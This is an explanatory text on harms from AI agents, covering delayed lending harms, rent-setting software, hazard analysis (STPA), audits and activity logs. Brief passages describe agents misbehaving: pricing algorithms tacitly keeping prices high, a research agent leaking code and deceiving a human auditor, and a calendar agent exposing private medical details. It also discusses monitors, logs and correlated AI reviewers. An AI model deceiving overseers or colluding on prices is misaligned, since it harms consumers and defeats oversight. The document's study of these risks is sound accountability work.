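Other harms appear only after a delay, because a decision changes the people it affects. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) model a bank that lends to two groups with different credit scores. Repaying a loan raises the borrower's score and defaulting lowers it. If ρ is a borrower's chance of repaying, the expected change is

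$$\Delta = c_{+}\,\rho + c_{-}(1-\rho)$$

where *c*₊ is the gain from repaying and *c*₋, a negative number, is the loss from defaulting.

Suppose repaying a loan adds 50 points and defaulting removes 100. The bank earns $1,000 from a repaid loan and loses $4,000 on a default. Group A has 100 applicants, of whom 20 have a 90% chance of repaying and 80 have a 50% chance. Group B has 400 applicants, of whom 240 have a 90% chance and 160 have a 50% chance.

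A bank that wants only profit lends to everyone with a 90% chance of repaying, which is 20% of group A and 60% of group B. A regulator then requires it to lend to both groups at the same rate. The bank could comply by refusing 160 good customers in group B, which would give up an expected $80,000, or by making 40 risky loans in group A, which would lose an expected $60,000. The risky loans are cheaper.

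| Group A | Loans | Expected change per safer borrower | Expected change per riskier borrower | Average change across the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 20 | +35 points | No loans | +7 points |
| Equal lending rates | 60 | +35 points | −25 points | −3 points |

On the day the bank adopts the rule, its lending looks fairer. A year later, the average score in group A has fallen, and its members will find it harder to borrow. Each of the 40 riskier borrowers got the loan they asked for, so none would have seemed to be a victim at the time.

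Liu and colleagues show that a rule requiring equal lending rates across groups can raise a group's scores, lower them or leave them unchanged, as can a rule requiring equal lending rates among people who would repay. They don't conclude that such rules usually harm the groups they are meant to help. A fairness rule is less likely to harm a group if the bank underestimates how reliably that group repays, because the rule brings in good borrowers whom the bank had wrongly refused. The model covers a single round of lending and assumes that a refusal leaves an applicant's score unchanged. If refusal also does damage, cautious lending is more harmful than the model suggests.

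Over time, a fairer lending rule can also be better for both the bank and the disadvantaged group. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) examine when this happens in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*. For rules that never reduce lending to either group, it happens if borrowers who just meet the bank's break-even point become less costly to the bank after getting a loan than they would have been after a refusal. A loan that pays for training could have this effect.

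They also warn that a bank judging itself by how accurately it predicts repayment may seem to improve because its applicants have become worse off, and so are easier to reject correctly. A lender that lets an agent approve loans therefore needs to track borrowers' finances after the decision, as well as the agent's accuracy.

### Rent-setting software

Chan and colleagues' main example of a systemic harm is rent-setting software. They cite 2022 reporting that a single algorithm may have contributed significantly to rising rents across the United States. The software, made by RealPage, used lease data from competing landlords to recommend what each should charge. Tenants offered a higher rent had no way of knowing that neighbouring landlords were using the same software.

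The US Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024, alleging that landlords were sharing private information instead of competing. In November 2025, the two sides proposed a settlement that would stop the software from using competitors' non-public data to recommend rents and would limit its training data to information at least 12 months old. RealPage did not admit wrongdoing, and the settlement does not establish whether the conduct was unlawful price fixing, as Köbis and colleagues described it.

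RealPage's software mostly recommended rents, and landlords could reject its recommendations. An agent that set rents itself would have a more direct impact. It might not need private data to keep rents high, since Sharp and colleagues cite research in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above competitive levels without any agreement. A ban on sharing private data would not prevent that.

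### Two ways to lose collective control

The largest harms that Chan and colleagues anticipate are two forms of *collective disempowerment*, the loss of a community's ability to govern itself.

In the first, power passes from people to the systems themselves. A government might openly hand a decision such as tax policy to an agent, but the change could also be gradual. One department might delegate its casework and another its budgeting, each to save money, and neither would see its choice as a threat to democracy. Officials may then be unable to explain what the government is doing. When an agent plans over a long period, understanding one of its decisions isn't enough to understand the plan. Chan and colleagues cite the philosopher Seth Lazar, who argues that citizens cannot meaningfully consent to power if they don't know the reasons for its decisions.

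In the second form, power concentrates in the few companies that build the systems. Chan and colleagues borrow the term "coding elite" for the developers, executives, investors and professors who already benefit from controlling widely used software. Training the largest models is so expensive that only a few companies can afford it. As agents become able to do more jobs, those companies gain influence over more of society.

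A council whose staff can no longer decide benefit claims without an agent has lost power both to the system and to its supplier, which can change the agent's rules or raise its price. These two losses call for different remedies. Competition between suppliers would reduce the supplier's power over the council, but it would not help staff understand their own decisions.

Chan and colleagues stress that handing power to the systems would be a collective human choice and is not inevitable. In 2023 they could offer only early signs, and neither of their two predictions is easy to test. The first would gain support if a public body switched off its agent for a random sample of cases and found that its staff could no longer decide them, or if officials could not explain a series of the agent's decisions. If voters choose a new policy and the agent's decisions don't change to match it, control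 has moved to the agent. If staff can still decide cases without the agent, explain its decisions and change the results, people still hold the power even though the agent does the work.

To confirm the second, researchers would need to know how much of agents' work depends on each supplier, and whether customers leave when a supplier raises prices or changes its terms. Three companies supply the models for most prominent agents, which shows dependence, but customers who can easily switch between them still have some bargaining power. Stronger evidence would be a supplier imposing unpopular terms on governments or large customers and losing almost none of them.

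To show who gains from agents, Sharp and colleagues also suggest tracking agent use by income and region, comparing free and paid agents on the same tasks, and setting agents of different ability against each other. Project Deal was a small test of this last kind. Repeating it with strangers, larger sums and the agents companies actually use would help show whether people with weaker agents also get worse terms on rents, wages and insurance claims.

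## Analysing hazards before an agent is deployed

Trials like Project Deal measure agents that are already running, but an organisation can also look for harm earlier, while the design is still easy to change. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that the opportunity to add meaningful controls to an agent can shrink substantially after deployment. Engineers have to find the dangers in aircraft and nuclear plants before building them, and researchers have begun to apply one of their methods, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), to AI.

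### Accidents as failures of control

Older methods of safety engineering mostly look for parts that break. In Failure Mode and Effects Analysis, which dates from the 1940s, engineers list every part or step and ask how it could fail. They score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiply the scores to decide which to tackle first. This works well for a part such as a tyre, but a system can also do harm when every part works as its designers intended. For example, a thermostat that hangs above a radiator will switch off the heating while the rest of the room is still cold, although neither the thermostat nor the boiler is broken.

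In the early 2000s, the engineer Nancy Leveson proposed that accidents happen when nothing keeps a system within safe limits. She and John Thomas later developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) from this idea. The method describes a system as a hierarchy of controllers, each of which may be a person, a team, a program or an institution. A controller acts on whatever is below it and receives feedback about the results. It also has a *process model*, its picture of the thing it controls. For example, a thermostat's process model is a single temperature reading, which may be wrong for the room as a whole if the sensor is badly placed.

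### Losses and hazards in a welfare office

Suppose a welfare office wants an agent to check whether people on income support still qualify. The agent would write to claimants for documents, fetch their wage records from the tax authority, and suspend payments when something doesn't match or doesn't arrive.

This office is invented, but automated benefit decisions have gone badly wrong before. Australia's Robodebt scheme spread people's yearly income evenly across the year and billed many of them for debts they didn't owe. The Dutch government resigned in 2021 after officials wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) lists both among its cases about government benefits, though neither involved a language-model agent.

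The analysis starts with *losses*, which are outcomes that somebody with a stake in the system finds unacceptable. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, find them by listing the people a system affects, asking what each of them values, and turning each value into its opposite. The welfare office might list four:

- An entitled claimant cannot pay for food or rent.
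- Some groups of claimants wait longer or have to prove more than others, without good reason.
- The office pays people who are not entitled.
- Private documents reach people who have no right to see them.

Safety engineers traditionally count deaths, injuries and damage to property or the environment as losses, but the definition of a loss also covers unfair treatment. *E-LENS* (Zhou and Chen, 2025) includes loss of fairness in its account of STPA, which it applies to software that shortlists job applicants. Once unfairness is listed as a loss, the analyst has to look, at every later step, for ways the system could cause it.

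A *hazard* is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under the worst conditions outside the system. The office can't control when a landlord demands the rent or whether a claimant has savings, but it can control whether a payment goes out. One hazard is therefore that an entitled claimant has no payment coming. STPA is a worst-case method (*RL-STPA*, 2026), so the analyst assumes that the rent is due tomorrow and the claimant's bank account is empty.

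### Who controls what

The next step is to draw the control structure, which engineers show as a diagram with the highest authority at the top. The table below describes the structure in words, starting with the claimant.

| Who | What they can do | What they find out |
|---|---|---|
| Claimant | Send documents, telephone, appeal | What the agent's letters say and whether the money arrived |
| Agent | Request documents, suspend and resume payments | What is in the uploaded files and tax records |
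| Caseworker | Reverse a suspension, label paper documents so that the agent can find them | What the agent's summaries say and what claimants report by telephone |
| Office manager | Set the agent's deadlines and permissions, hire caseworkers | How many cases the office closed each week |
| Ministry | Set the rules of entitlement and a savings target | How many payments the office suspended and how much it saved |

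The company that maintains the agent's scaffold belongs in the structure too, because an update could change what the agent does with an unreadable file.

Claimants know whether their money arrived, but the table already shows that this information never gets past the caseworker, so the manager and the ministry would see the same figures whether the suspensions were right or wrong.

Formal authority can also mislead the analyst about who controls whom. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applies STPA to software that warns doctors about sepsis in premature babies. Doctors control how the software is used if they are free to ignore a warning, but the software in effect controls them if the hospital requires them to act on it. The same could happen in the welfare office if caseworkers had to justify every suspension they reversed but none that they left in place. The analyst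 should draw the control structure for both cases.

### Four unsafe suspensions

The analyst then asks how each action in the structure could create a hazard. STPA provides four possibilities, shown here for the agent's power to suspend a payment.

| How the action is unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing | A claimant reports a new full-time job, but the agent doesn't suspend the payment, and the claimant builds up a debt to the office |
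| Wrongly given | The agent suspends the payment of a claimant whose wages vary from month to month but stay within the yearly limit |
| Badly timed | The agent suspends the payment while the claimant's documents are still in the post |
| Wrongly prolonged | The agent keeps the payment suspended after the claimant has proved that she is entitled |

The same questions apply to people. The ministry might set its savings target before anyone knows the agent's error rate, or keep the target after the errors become known.

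### From one suspension to the ministry

The last step is to write *loss scenarios*, which explain why an unsafe action might happen. For example, this scenario explains how a suspension could last too long. A cleaner with three employers forgets to send one payslip, and the agent suspends her payment, as the rules allow. She has no scanner, so she takes the payslip to the front desk the next morning. A clerk scans it into a queue, where it waits for a caseworker to label it. The agent searches only labelled files, so it doesn't find the payslip and leaves the suspension in place, and three weeks later she cannot pay her rent.

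Every component has worked as designed, so the analyst asks why the queue is three weeks long. The manager cut the caseworkers from six to two when the agent arrived. The office counts a suspended case as closed, so the delay doesn't appear in the manager's weekly figures. The ministry records a saving when a payment stops but doesn't subtract the arrears the office pays later. As a result, nobody who can hire another caseworker has a reason to do so.

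The scenario also leads to unfair treatment. People who bring in paper documents are likely to include many who are old, disabled or new to the country. Even if the agent suspended payments equally often and equally accurately in every group, these claimants would go without money for longer. A group fairness metric that covered only the decision to suspend would not capture this difference.

The payment system should be required to refuse or lift a suspension whenever a document from the claimant is waiting for a caseworker. Telling the agent to take care with paper documents would not help, because it cannot find them. Doshi and colleagues recommend enforcing such requirements with software outside the agent, much as Replit now protects its live database. The office would also have to keep paying claimants while their documents wait, which gives the manager a reason to hire more caseworkers.

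Each new requirement needs the same analysis. For example, some people might send blank pages to keep their payments coming. The requirement still seems worthwhile, because the office could recover much of that money later, whereas an eviction is hard to undo. The ministry should also require the office to report how many days entitled claimants went without money and how those claimants had submitted their documents.

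### What trials on AI have found

Most trials of STPA on AI have used systems simpler than this agent. In *Beyond the ML Model* (2023), Rismani, Shelby and colleagues studied tools that generate images from text. They held workshops with 15 artists and interviewed eight people who developed or evaluated such tools. They then identified 22 unsafe actions in preparing training data, 16 in combining the model with safety filters, and nine in an artist's use of the finished tool.

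Some of these problems would not show up in any test of the model. For example, the ethics team might tell the product team what to filter only after it was too late to build the filter. The researchers also tried the older failure-mode method on the same stages. It too found dangers that were new to them, such as a language filter that removes recently coined English words, but STPA found more problems in how teams dealt with one another.

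The researchers had to assume that a particular team set the requirements, that the tool had exactly two filters, and that the artist was a filmmaker working for a client. They checked their findings against published research but admit that it is hard to validate predictions of failures that haven't happened.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) examines an agent that does research inside an AI company and might leak the company's code. One unsafe action is that the security team shuts the agent down too late. Mylius traces this to managers who want to finish important research and to security staff who lack the authority to overrule them. In another scenario, the agent persuades the human auditor that a malicious program is harmless.

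Mylius concludes that STPA can find causes that less structured methods may miss. This is plausible, but Mylius compared STPA with a published sketch of a safety argument that was never meant to be exhaustive. Mylius also took the company's structure from that sketch, not from a real company, and traced the causes of only four unsafe actions.

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, tried to work out the control structure of a typical leading AI company from public documents. Using a related method that looks for gaps in a plan, they recorded about 50 points where the published account was incomplete or inconsistent. The documents named somebody who could widen an agent's deployment but nobody who could narrow it or pause the agent. Companies may have assigned these powers privately, but outsiders cannot check.

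Doshi and colleagues went furthest in turning an analysis into working rules. In their example, an agent that resolves calendar clashes moves a meeting to make room for its user's appointment at a sexual health clinic, then reveals the reason in an email to colleagues. They wrote a rule that no email may contain information private to someone other than its recipient. They then built a mathematical model of the system and had software search every sequence of steps up to a fixed length. The software found leaks without the rules and none with them. This proof applies only to the model and not to a deployed agent, and the rule works only if somebody has correctly labelled the appointment as private.

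None of these trials checked whether the analysis prevented harm once a system was in use. The nearest evidence is a Google pilot that Mylius cites, in which two engineers spent five months, part-time, applying STPA to the reliability of an online service. Google judged in hindsight that finding these defects earlier through the analysis would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This is the company's own assessment, and reliability is easier to define than fairness.

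### Impact assessments and interviews

Accountability researchers have developed other ways to examine a system before release. In an *algorithmic impact assessment*, an organisation describes whom a system will affect and how, usually by answering a set of questions. Since 2020, Canada's federal departments have had to complete one for automated decisions and publish the results. The answers produce a score that places the system at one of four impact levels, and a person must make the final decision at the top two.

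An impact assessment could keep the welfare agent from suspending payments at all, because its decisions affect poor people's income and are hard to reverse. But a standard questionnaire would probably not reveal the queue of unlabelled payslips. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues see the main difference between the two approaches as STPA's ability to connect each harm to a particular design decision. An impact assessment also depends heavily on the candour of the organisation that fills it in, which usually wants to use the system.

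*Context specification* starts from what people in and around the organisation say matters to them. Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026), in *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, propose that evaluators collect documents, hold interviews and workshops, and group the concerns they hear. They define each concern precisely enough to measure and record it in a "Context Brief", along with the evidence they need and what they still don't know. In the welfare office, part of the brief might look like this:

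| Concern | What to measure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A claimant handed in a payslip and heard nothing | Time without money that the claimant was owed | Days from the arrival of a document to the next payment |
| A caseworker has no time to read the agent's summaries | Over-reliance on the agent | Share of planted errors that caseworkers catch |
| A manager doubts that the agent saves any work | Productivity | Hours saved, minus hours spent on complaints and arrears |

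The office could not calculate any of these by testing the agent alone. Holmes and colleagues distinguish evidence a computer test can provide from evidence evaluators can get only by watching people at work. All three rows need the second kind.

Context specification is weaker than STPA at explaining causes. The office would know from the brief to count the days, but the brief might not lead anyone to the ministry's method of recording savings. A sensible order would be to hold the interviews first, use the concerns as losses in STPA, and then use the measures to check whether the requirements work. Context specification also has less evidence behind it than STPA, because Holmes and colleagues illustrate it only with a hypothetical rail company that buys hiring software.

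### Time, money and a mistaken diagram

In *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) interviewed 30 people who assess social and ethical risks at six companies. Most liked the structure that STPA offered, but many doubted that their employers would adopt it. A thorough analysis takes time, and product teams earn credit for launching products. One manager thought companies would have to hire "an entirely new type of person". These were first impressions, formed after an introduction to STPA of about five minutes.

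The image-tool analyses were incomplete, and each stage took the lead researcher 10 to 12 hours, not counting the workshops and interviews. A company might reasonably skip this work for an agent that books meeting rooms, but skipping it is much harder to justify for an agent that can stop somebody's income.

Language models can do some of the hazard analysis. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) describe one such tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*. It creates a blank entry for every combination of controller, action and type of error, so the model cannot skip one. The tool listed between 45 and 183 unsafe actions per system. They warn that such tools can cite safety standards that don't exist or write requirements too vague to test. A model also lacks local details, such as the tray of payslips at the front desk, unless someone supplies them.

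A human analyst could easily miss the tray too. The office manual probably says that staff add all documents to the claimant's file, so an analyst working from it would draw an arrow from the front desk to the agent and find nothing wrong. Carlucci and colleagues accept that different analysts would produce different structures and hazards, but argue that the method at least lets others inspect their judgements. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon suggest having several people do the analysis and comparing their lists. That helps only if they don't all rely on the same manual, so following ten real documents through the office would be a better check.

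### Agents whose actions nobody can list

In STPA, the analyst asks four questions about each action, so the analyst must be able to list the actions. An agent with ten tools can make 100,000 different sequences of five tool calls, if it can use a tool more than once. If one of the tools runs any code the agent writes, the number of possibilities has no practical limit. Doshi and colleagues therefore confine their method to agents built for a particular task. They argue that a general-purpose agent is hard to secure because nobody can state precisely what it should and shouldn't do.

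The welfare agent is easier to analyse because it can cause the main harm only through the payment system. The analyst can specify when that system must refuse to suspend a payment, without predicting how the agent will decide to suspend one. This doesn't work for harms that can't be blocked at a single point. For example, the agent's letters could frighten people into giving up their claims, and no simple rule can recognise every frightening letter.

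Several agents working together are even harder to analyse. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) does not cover systems with more than one AI agent or those in which people and AI share control. The office should also repeat the relevant parts of its analysis whenever its supplier changes the model or the manager gives the agent another tool, because either change can make the old analysis wrong.

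Sometimes the best requirement is that the agent can't take an action at all. The office could let the agent gather documents but leave suspensions to caseworkers. It would then have to ask the four questions about the caseworkers, who might approve the agent's suggestions out of habit.

### Who gets to define a loss

STPA only examines how a system could cause the losses that analysts have listed. In Mylius's example, all six are losses to the AI company, including its intellectual property, reputation and money, although Mylius notes that a full analysis might add losses to others. The study of image tools based its losses on what artists and developers said they valued, such as creativity and quality, but it invited only artists who already used the tools. It mentions artists' fears for their livelihoods and their objections to the use of their work as training data, but does not list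 either as a loss.

Context specification has the same weakness in practice. Holmes and colleagues say the process should include people whom the system may disadvantage. In their example, a rail company lists job candidates among those affected, but the evaluators interview only hiring staff, managers and senior leaders. Holmes and colleagues also suggest that a language model could stand in for people who are difficult to contact directly. A model could generate general concerns, such as claimants' dislike of delays, but it would have no record of recent events at this front desk.

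The practitioners whom Rismani, Shelby and colleagues interviewed in 2022 knew about this problem. One said that working out who takes part when a company assesses risks is a major challenge. Another pointed out that finding outsiders, explaining the project to them and helping them contribute all take time.

Including claimants in the analysis may not be enough. In the process that Doshi and colleagues describe, the team lists all the losses, and then someone decides which are important enough to address. In the welfare office, that would probably be the manager with the savings target. The office could pay people whose benefits it has suspended to help write the list before anyone draws a diagram. It could then publish the list, with a reason for every loss it decided not to address. Claimants would still have no veto, but an advice charity or a councillor could challenge the reasons before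 the agent stopped its first payment.

Some claimants may say that no agent should have this power, or that the office should stop asking for so many payslips. STPA cannot settle such questions. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues give the example of software that guesses people's gender, which the method could make slightly safer without addressing whether anyone should automate that judgement. An office that treats a completed hazard analysis as permission to deploy falls into the solutionism trap. Before the analysis begins, the office should agree with claimants on which findings would make it abandon the agent.

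## Auditing agents and keeping records of what they do

A hazard analysis produces requirements, such as that the payment system must refuse to suspend a claimant whose document is waiting for a caseworker. Somebody then has to check that the supplier built this in and that it still works a year later. An audit is a structured examination of a system against stated criteria like this one. The AI Now Institute sorts audits by who conducts them: a company's own staff (first-party), contractors it hires (second-party), or outsiders with no such tie (third-party). *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) warns that without clear standards, it is hard to verify claims that products have been audited.

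### The five stages of an internal audit

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) sets out a procedure that a company's auditors can follow before the company releases a product. The paper illustrates the procedure with an invented consultancy that has two clients. One wants software that screens for child abuse, and the other wants a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles.

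In the *scoping* stage, the auditors ask what the software is for, which of the company's ethical principles apply and whom it could affect. They hardly touch the software itself. A review board that includes independent experts and people from marginalised groups discusses the idea. A bad abuse screener could split up a family or leave a child in danger, while the booth seems unlikely to cause more than annoyance.

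In the *mapping* stage, the auditors find out who is building each part and interview the engineers, because decisions that make sense to separate teams can cause problems when combined. They also start a Failure Mode and Effects Analysis, which shows that the booth's software may fail for people who smile differently, including some autistic people and people from cultures with other customs about smiling in photographs.

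The auditors then *collect documents*, using a checklist of what the product team should have written. A "datasheet" explains how the team gathered its data, and a "model card" describes what a model is for and how well it works for different groups. The booth's datasheet shows that almost 78% of the faces in the training data belong to people aged 45 or under.

During *testing*, the auditors try to make the software fail, starting with the most serious risks from the mapping stage. For the abuse screener, they might run a paired test with invented profiles that differ only in signs of race or income. They then rate each risk by its likelihood and severity.

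In the *reflection* stage, the auditors compare the results with the company's principles and agree on repairs with the engineers. They put the evidence in a "design history file", an idea from the medical-device industry, so that others can reconstruct the main decisions. The booth could go ahead after its developers retrain the model on more varied faces and add a screen asking for permission. The company might delay or cancel the abuse screener.

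Internal auditors can examine training data and unfinished models, which outsiders rarely see, and they can stop a product before it hurts anyone. But Raji and colleagues acknowledge that these auditors share their employer's interests, and they do not specify how similar two groups' error rates must be for a system to pass. Their example uses imaginary clients, so it cannot show that a real company would give up a contract because its auditors objected.

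### How Gender Shades changed products

Outside auditors can put pressure on a company by publishing what they find. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, a test of software from IBM, Microsoft and Face++ that classified people's gender from photographs. The worst system misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women, while none misclassified more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

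All three companies released new versions within months. Deborah Raji and Buolamwini then repeated the test and found that the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen from 34.7% to 17.0% at IBM, from 20.8% to 1.5% at Microsoft and from 34.5% to 4.1% at Face++. They also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had left out, and found error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for the same group. The comparison suggests that public criticism helped bring about the improvements, although five companies are too few to rule out other explanations.

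The audit worked without inside access because the auditors could send the same photographs to each service and count the wrong answers. They could also repeat the test after the companies made changes. But the companies were already selling the software when the auditors found the problem.

### Why one test is not enough for an agent

An agent may behave differently each time it does the same task, as the repeated workdays in CoworkerBench showed. Suppose the welfare office's agent breaks a rule in 2% of runs on a certain type of case. If an auditor runs that case 50 times, the chance of seeing no violation at all is

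$$0.98^{50} \approx 0.36$$

The auditor would need 149 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

Deployers also change what an agent can do. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) points out that pre-release tests don't account for the tools that users and deployers connect later. HubSpot's Breeze, which Staufer and colleagues examined, lets businesses build agents from templates. These agents need approval to act by default, but customers can set up agents that start automatically and work in the background without approval. Neither HubSpot nor its customers can audit the whole system alone, because HubSpot cannot foresee every use and its customers cannot inspect the underlying model.

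Like a hazard analysis, an audit can go out of date when the supplier replaces the model. The welfare office might still have a certificate on file for a model that no longer handles its cases.

Finally, a sequence of individually acceptable actions may cause harm. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes agent "skills", or add-on capabilities, that pass separate safety reviews but break regulations when an agent combines them. For example, one skill might correctly summarise a claimant's medical letter, and another might correctly copy case summaries into a shared office calendar. An auditor who tested each skill separately would miss that together they reveal the claimant's medical details to the whole office.

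*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) compares how well different designs supply six types of information needed to reconstruct a decision. Software that follows fixed rules fully supplies five of them by design. Agents fully supply none, because the decision and the evidence are scattered among several agents and outside services. These ratings come from one researcher's analysis of the designs, not from tests of working systems, and better record-keeping could raise them.

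### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

Because tests before release can miss so much, auditors also need information about what agents do once they are in use. Chan and colleagues (2024) call this *visibility* and propose three ways to increase it.

| Measure | What it does | Who would hold the information |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identifier | Shows that a message, payment or request came from an agent, and sometimes which agent | The deployer attaches it, and the website, bank or person at the other end can see it |
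| Real-time monitoring | Checks actions as they happen, and can flag or block them | The deployer sees all the agent's activity, and a tool provider sees requests to its own service; neither has to store them |
| Activity log | Keeps a record of the agent's inputs and outputs | The deployer can hold the full record, and each tool provider can record what reached its own service |

An identifier can link to an "agent card" that lists the agent's permissions, its underlying model, and the people and companies responsible for it. If several people report a financial scam, a regulator could use the identifier on the payments to find the deployer and ask it to shut the agent down.

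Monitoring works best for enforcing clear rules. A deployer could pause an unusually large payment until the user confirms it, much as a bank does when it suspects fraud. Monitoring can also combine information from many agents, for instance to detect sellers' agents raising their prices together. Monitoring cannot catch a problem that nobody recognises until months later. Logs can help with such problems, and investigators can use them after an accident, but only if the deployer has kept them long enough.

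All three measures depend heavily on deployers. A person who downloads a model and runs an agent on a private computer can avoid them. Chan and colleagues suggest that cloud-computing companies could watch for very large deployments, but small ones would still go unnoticed. Chan and colleagues recommend further research on all these measures, not immediate adoption.

Few developers had done much to make their agents identifiable by the end of 2025. Staufer and colleagues found that, of the 30 agents in their index, seven had published, stable details that websites could use to recognise them, while six presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically, which lets a website verify where they came from. Twenty-one agents had no documented practice of telling people by default that they were dealing with an AI. Records for users were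 more common, with ten agents providing a detailed trace of their actions and reasoning.

### What developers publish about safety

The same index shows how little an outsider can learn about an agent's safety before buying it. Staufer and colleagues looked for eight types of information on safety, evaluation and social impact for each of the 30 agents. They found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries.

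| Public information | Number of agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Developer refers to an AI safety framework | 15 |
| Scores on tests of capability | 9 |
| A safety document specific to the agent | 4 |
| Documented testing by a third party | 3 |
| No internal safety results | 25 |
| No information on third-party testing | 23 |

Elsewhere in the paper, Staufer and colleagues count only two agents with their own safety document, but the number is small either way. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight categories, while the agents from Moonshot AI and Manus had information in just one. Agents for businesses had the largest share of missing entries (66%), which is worrying because the businesses that buy them may use them on people who have no say in the purchase.

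Some claims of testing are also hard to assess. HubSpot reports that a security company tried to break into Breeze, but Staufer and colleagues found no account of the method or results. A buyer therefore can't tell whether the testers tried to trick the agent into misusing its permissions or only looked for weaknesses in the website around it.

Some companies may have run tests that they kept private. Staufer and colleagues gave the companies four weeks to correct their entries, but only four companies offered substantive comments. The counts are as of 31 December 2025, and some companies may have published more since. Even so, a welfare office choosing between these agents would have had to ask most suppliers privately for their safety results.

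### Turning a log into evidence

An auditor may find very little to use in a supplier's log. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) sets out five conditions for reaching a defensible verdict. The table applies them to the welfare office.

| Condition | What an auditor needs to know | How the office's log could fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | It shows that the agent searched the files but not what it searched for or found |
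| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | It shows the suspension but not two earlier attempts that the payment system blocked |
| Policy checkability | Did the agent follow the rules? | It doesn't show when the claimant's document arrived |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | It names the agent that suspended the payment but not the person or agent that requested it |
| Evidence integrity | Can anyone trust the record? | The supplier could change an entry without leaving a trace |

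If the rule forbids suspensions while a document is waiting and the log omits arrival times, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent broke the rule. The office therefore has to decide which rules it wants to check before choosing what to record. To make later changes detectable, it could add to each entry a code calculated from the previous one, so that a changed entry would no longer match the code in the next. A digital signature would also let an outsider check the record without relying on the supplier.

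Nian and colleagues tested parts of this approach. They found 617 security problems in six well-known open-source agent projects. Checking each action before it ran and writing a tamper-evident record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, so the delay is a weak reason to skip these steps. They could also recover some information about responsibility when ordinary logs were missing. These results don't show that auditors who apply the five conditions reach better verdicts. Their "Auditability Card", which would summarise how well an agent meets the conditions, is still a proposal.

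Hu and colleagues want the record to show *provenance*, meaning how each component and each party contributed to a result. They define a party's causal contribution to a harm as

$$\kappa = \Pr(\text{harm} \mid \text{what happened}) - \Pr(\text{harm} \mid \text{what would have happened without that party's decisions})$$

Suppose the office replays a case 100 times and the agent wrongly suspends the payment in 30 runs. When the office replaces the supplier's faulty file search with a neutral version, wrong suspensions fall to 10 in 100. The supplier's contribution is 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20. Hu and colleagues would hold the supplier responsible in proportion to this contribution if the supplier could reasonably have foreseen the harm.

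The formula can give misleading results when two causes are each sufficient. If a faulty search and a badly written instruction would each have caused the suspension alone, removing only one would not have prevented it, so both parties score zero. Hu and colleagues assign any unallocated responsibility to institutions that could have closed the gap, which might assign too little to the two parties. They call the measure a theoretical anchor and accept that nobody can observe it directly. Their preliminary experiments suggest that software can estimate contributions while an agent is still working, but the method for dividing responsibility remains a proposal.

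### How independent an auditor is

An auditor may also be less independent than it looks. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes grading each audit from 0 to 3 on who controls the auditor, how much technology the auditor shares with the system, and how easily someone could have altered the evidence. The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three. If the welfare office hired an outside firm that relied on a log the supplier could edit, the firm's independence would not make up for the weak evidence.

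Shared technology matters because companies increasingly use one agent to check another. If both run on the same model, they may miss the same mistakes. Ghanem and Al-Bander estimate how many independent opinions a panel of *n* reviewers is worth when the correlation between their mistakes is ρ:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

If the correlation between reviewers is 0.5, nine reviewers are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and adding more reviewers can never raise that figure above two. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families provided only about two independent votes.

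They also calculate that a conventional internal audit that uses a human team, a second agent and the provider's logs would reveal only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect. This figure comes from a mathematical model, not measurements of real audits. It depends on two assumed values, one of which is that 90% of the second agent's misses have causes it shares with the first agent. Nobody has yet shown that audits with higher grades find more faults.

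Ghanem and Al-Bander report a measurement of a related problem, that an authentic record may be incomplete. A company that verifies web pages checked a register of 3,413 addresses and excluded 82 because its software might have read only part of the page. A signature on such a record would show that nobody had changed it, but not whether part of the page was missing from it.

### Local Law 144 in New York City

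New York City has tried to make audits compulsory for hiring software. *Local Law 144* was the first law to require published bias audits of commercial AI products, according to *Null Compliance* (2024). The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool covered by the law must have it independently audited every year, publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. Each violation can cost up to $1,500 a day. The auditor calculates group fairness metrics for sex, race and ethnicity, but the law does not require any for age or disability, which are at issue in the Workday case.

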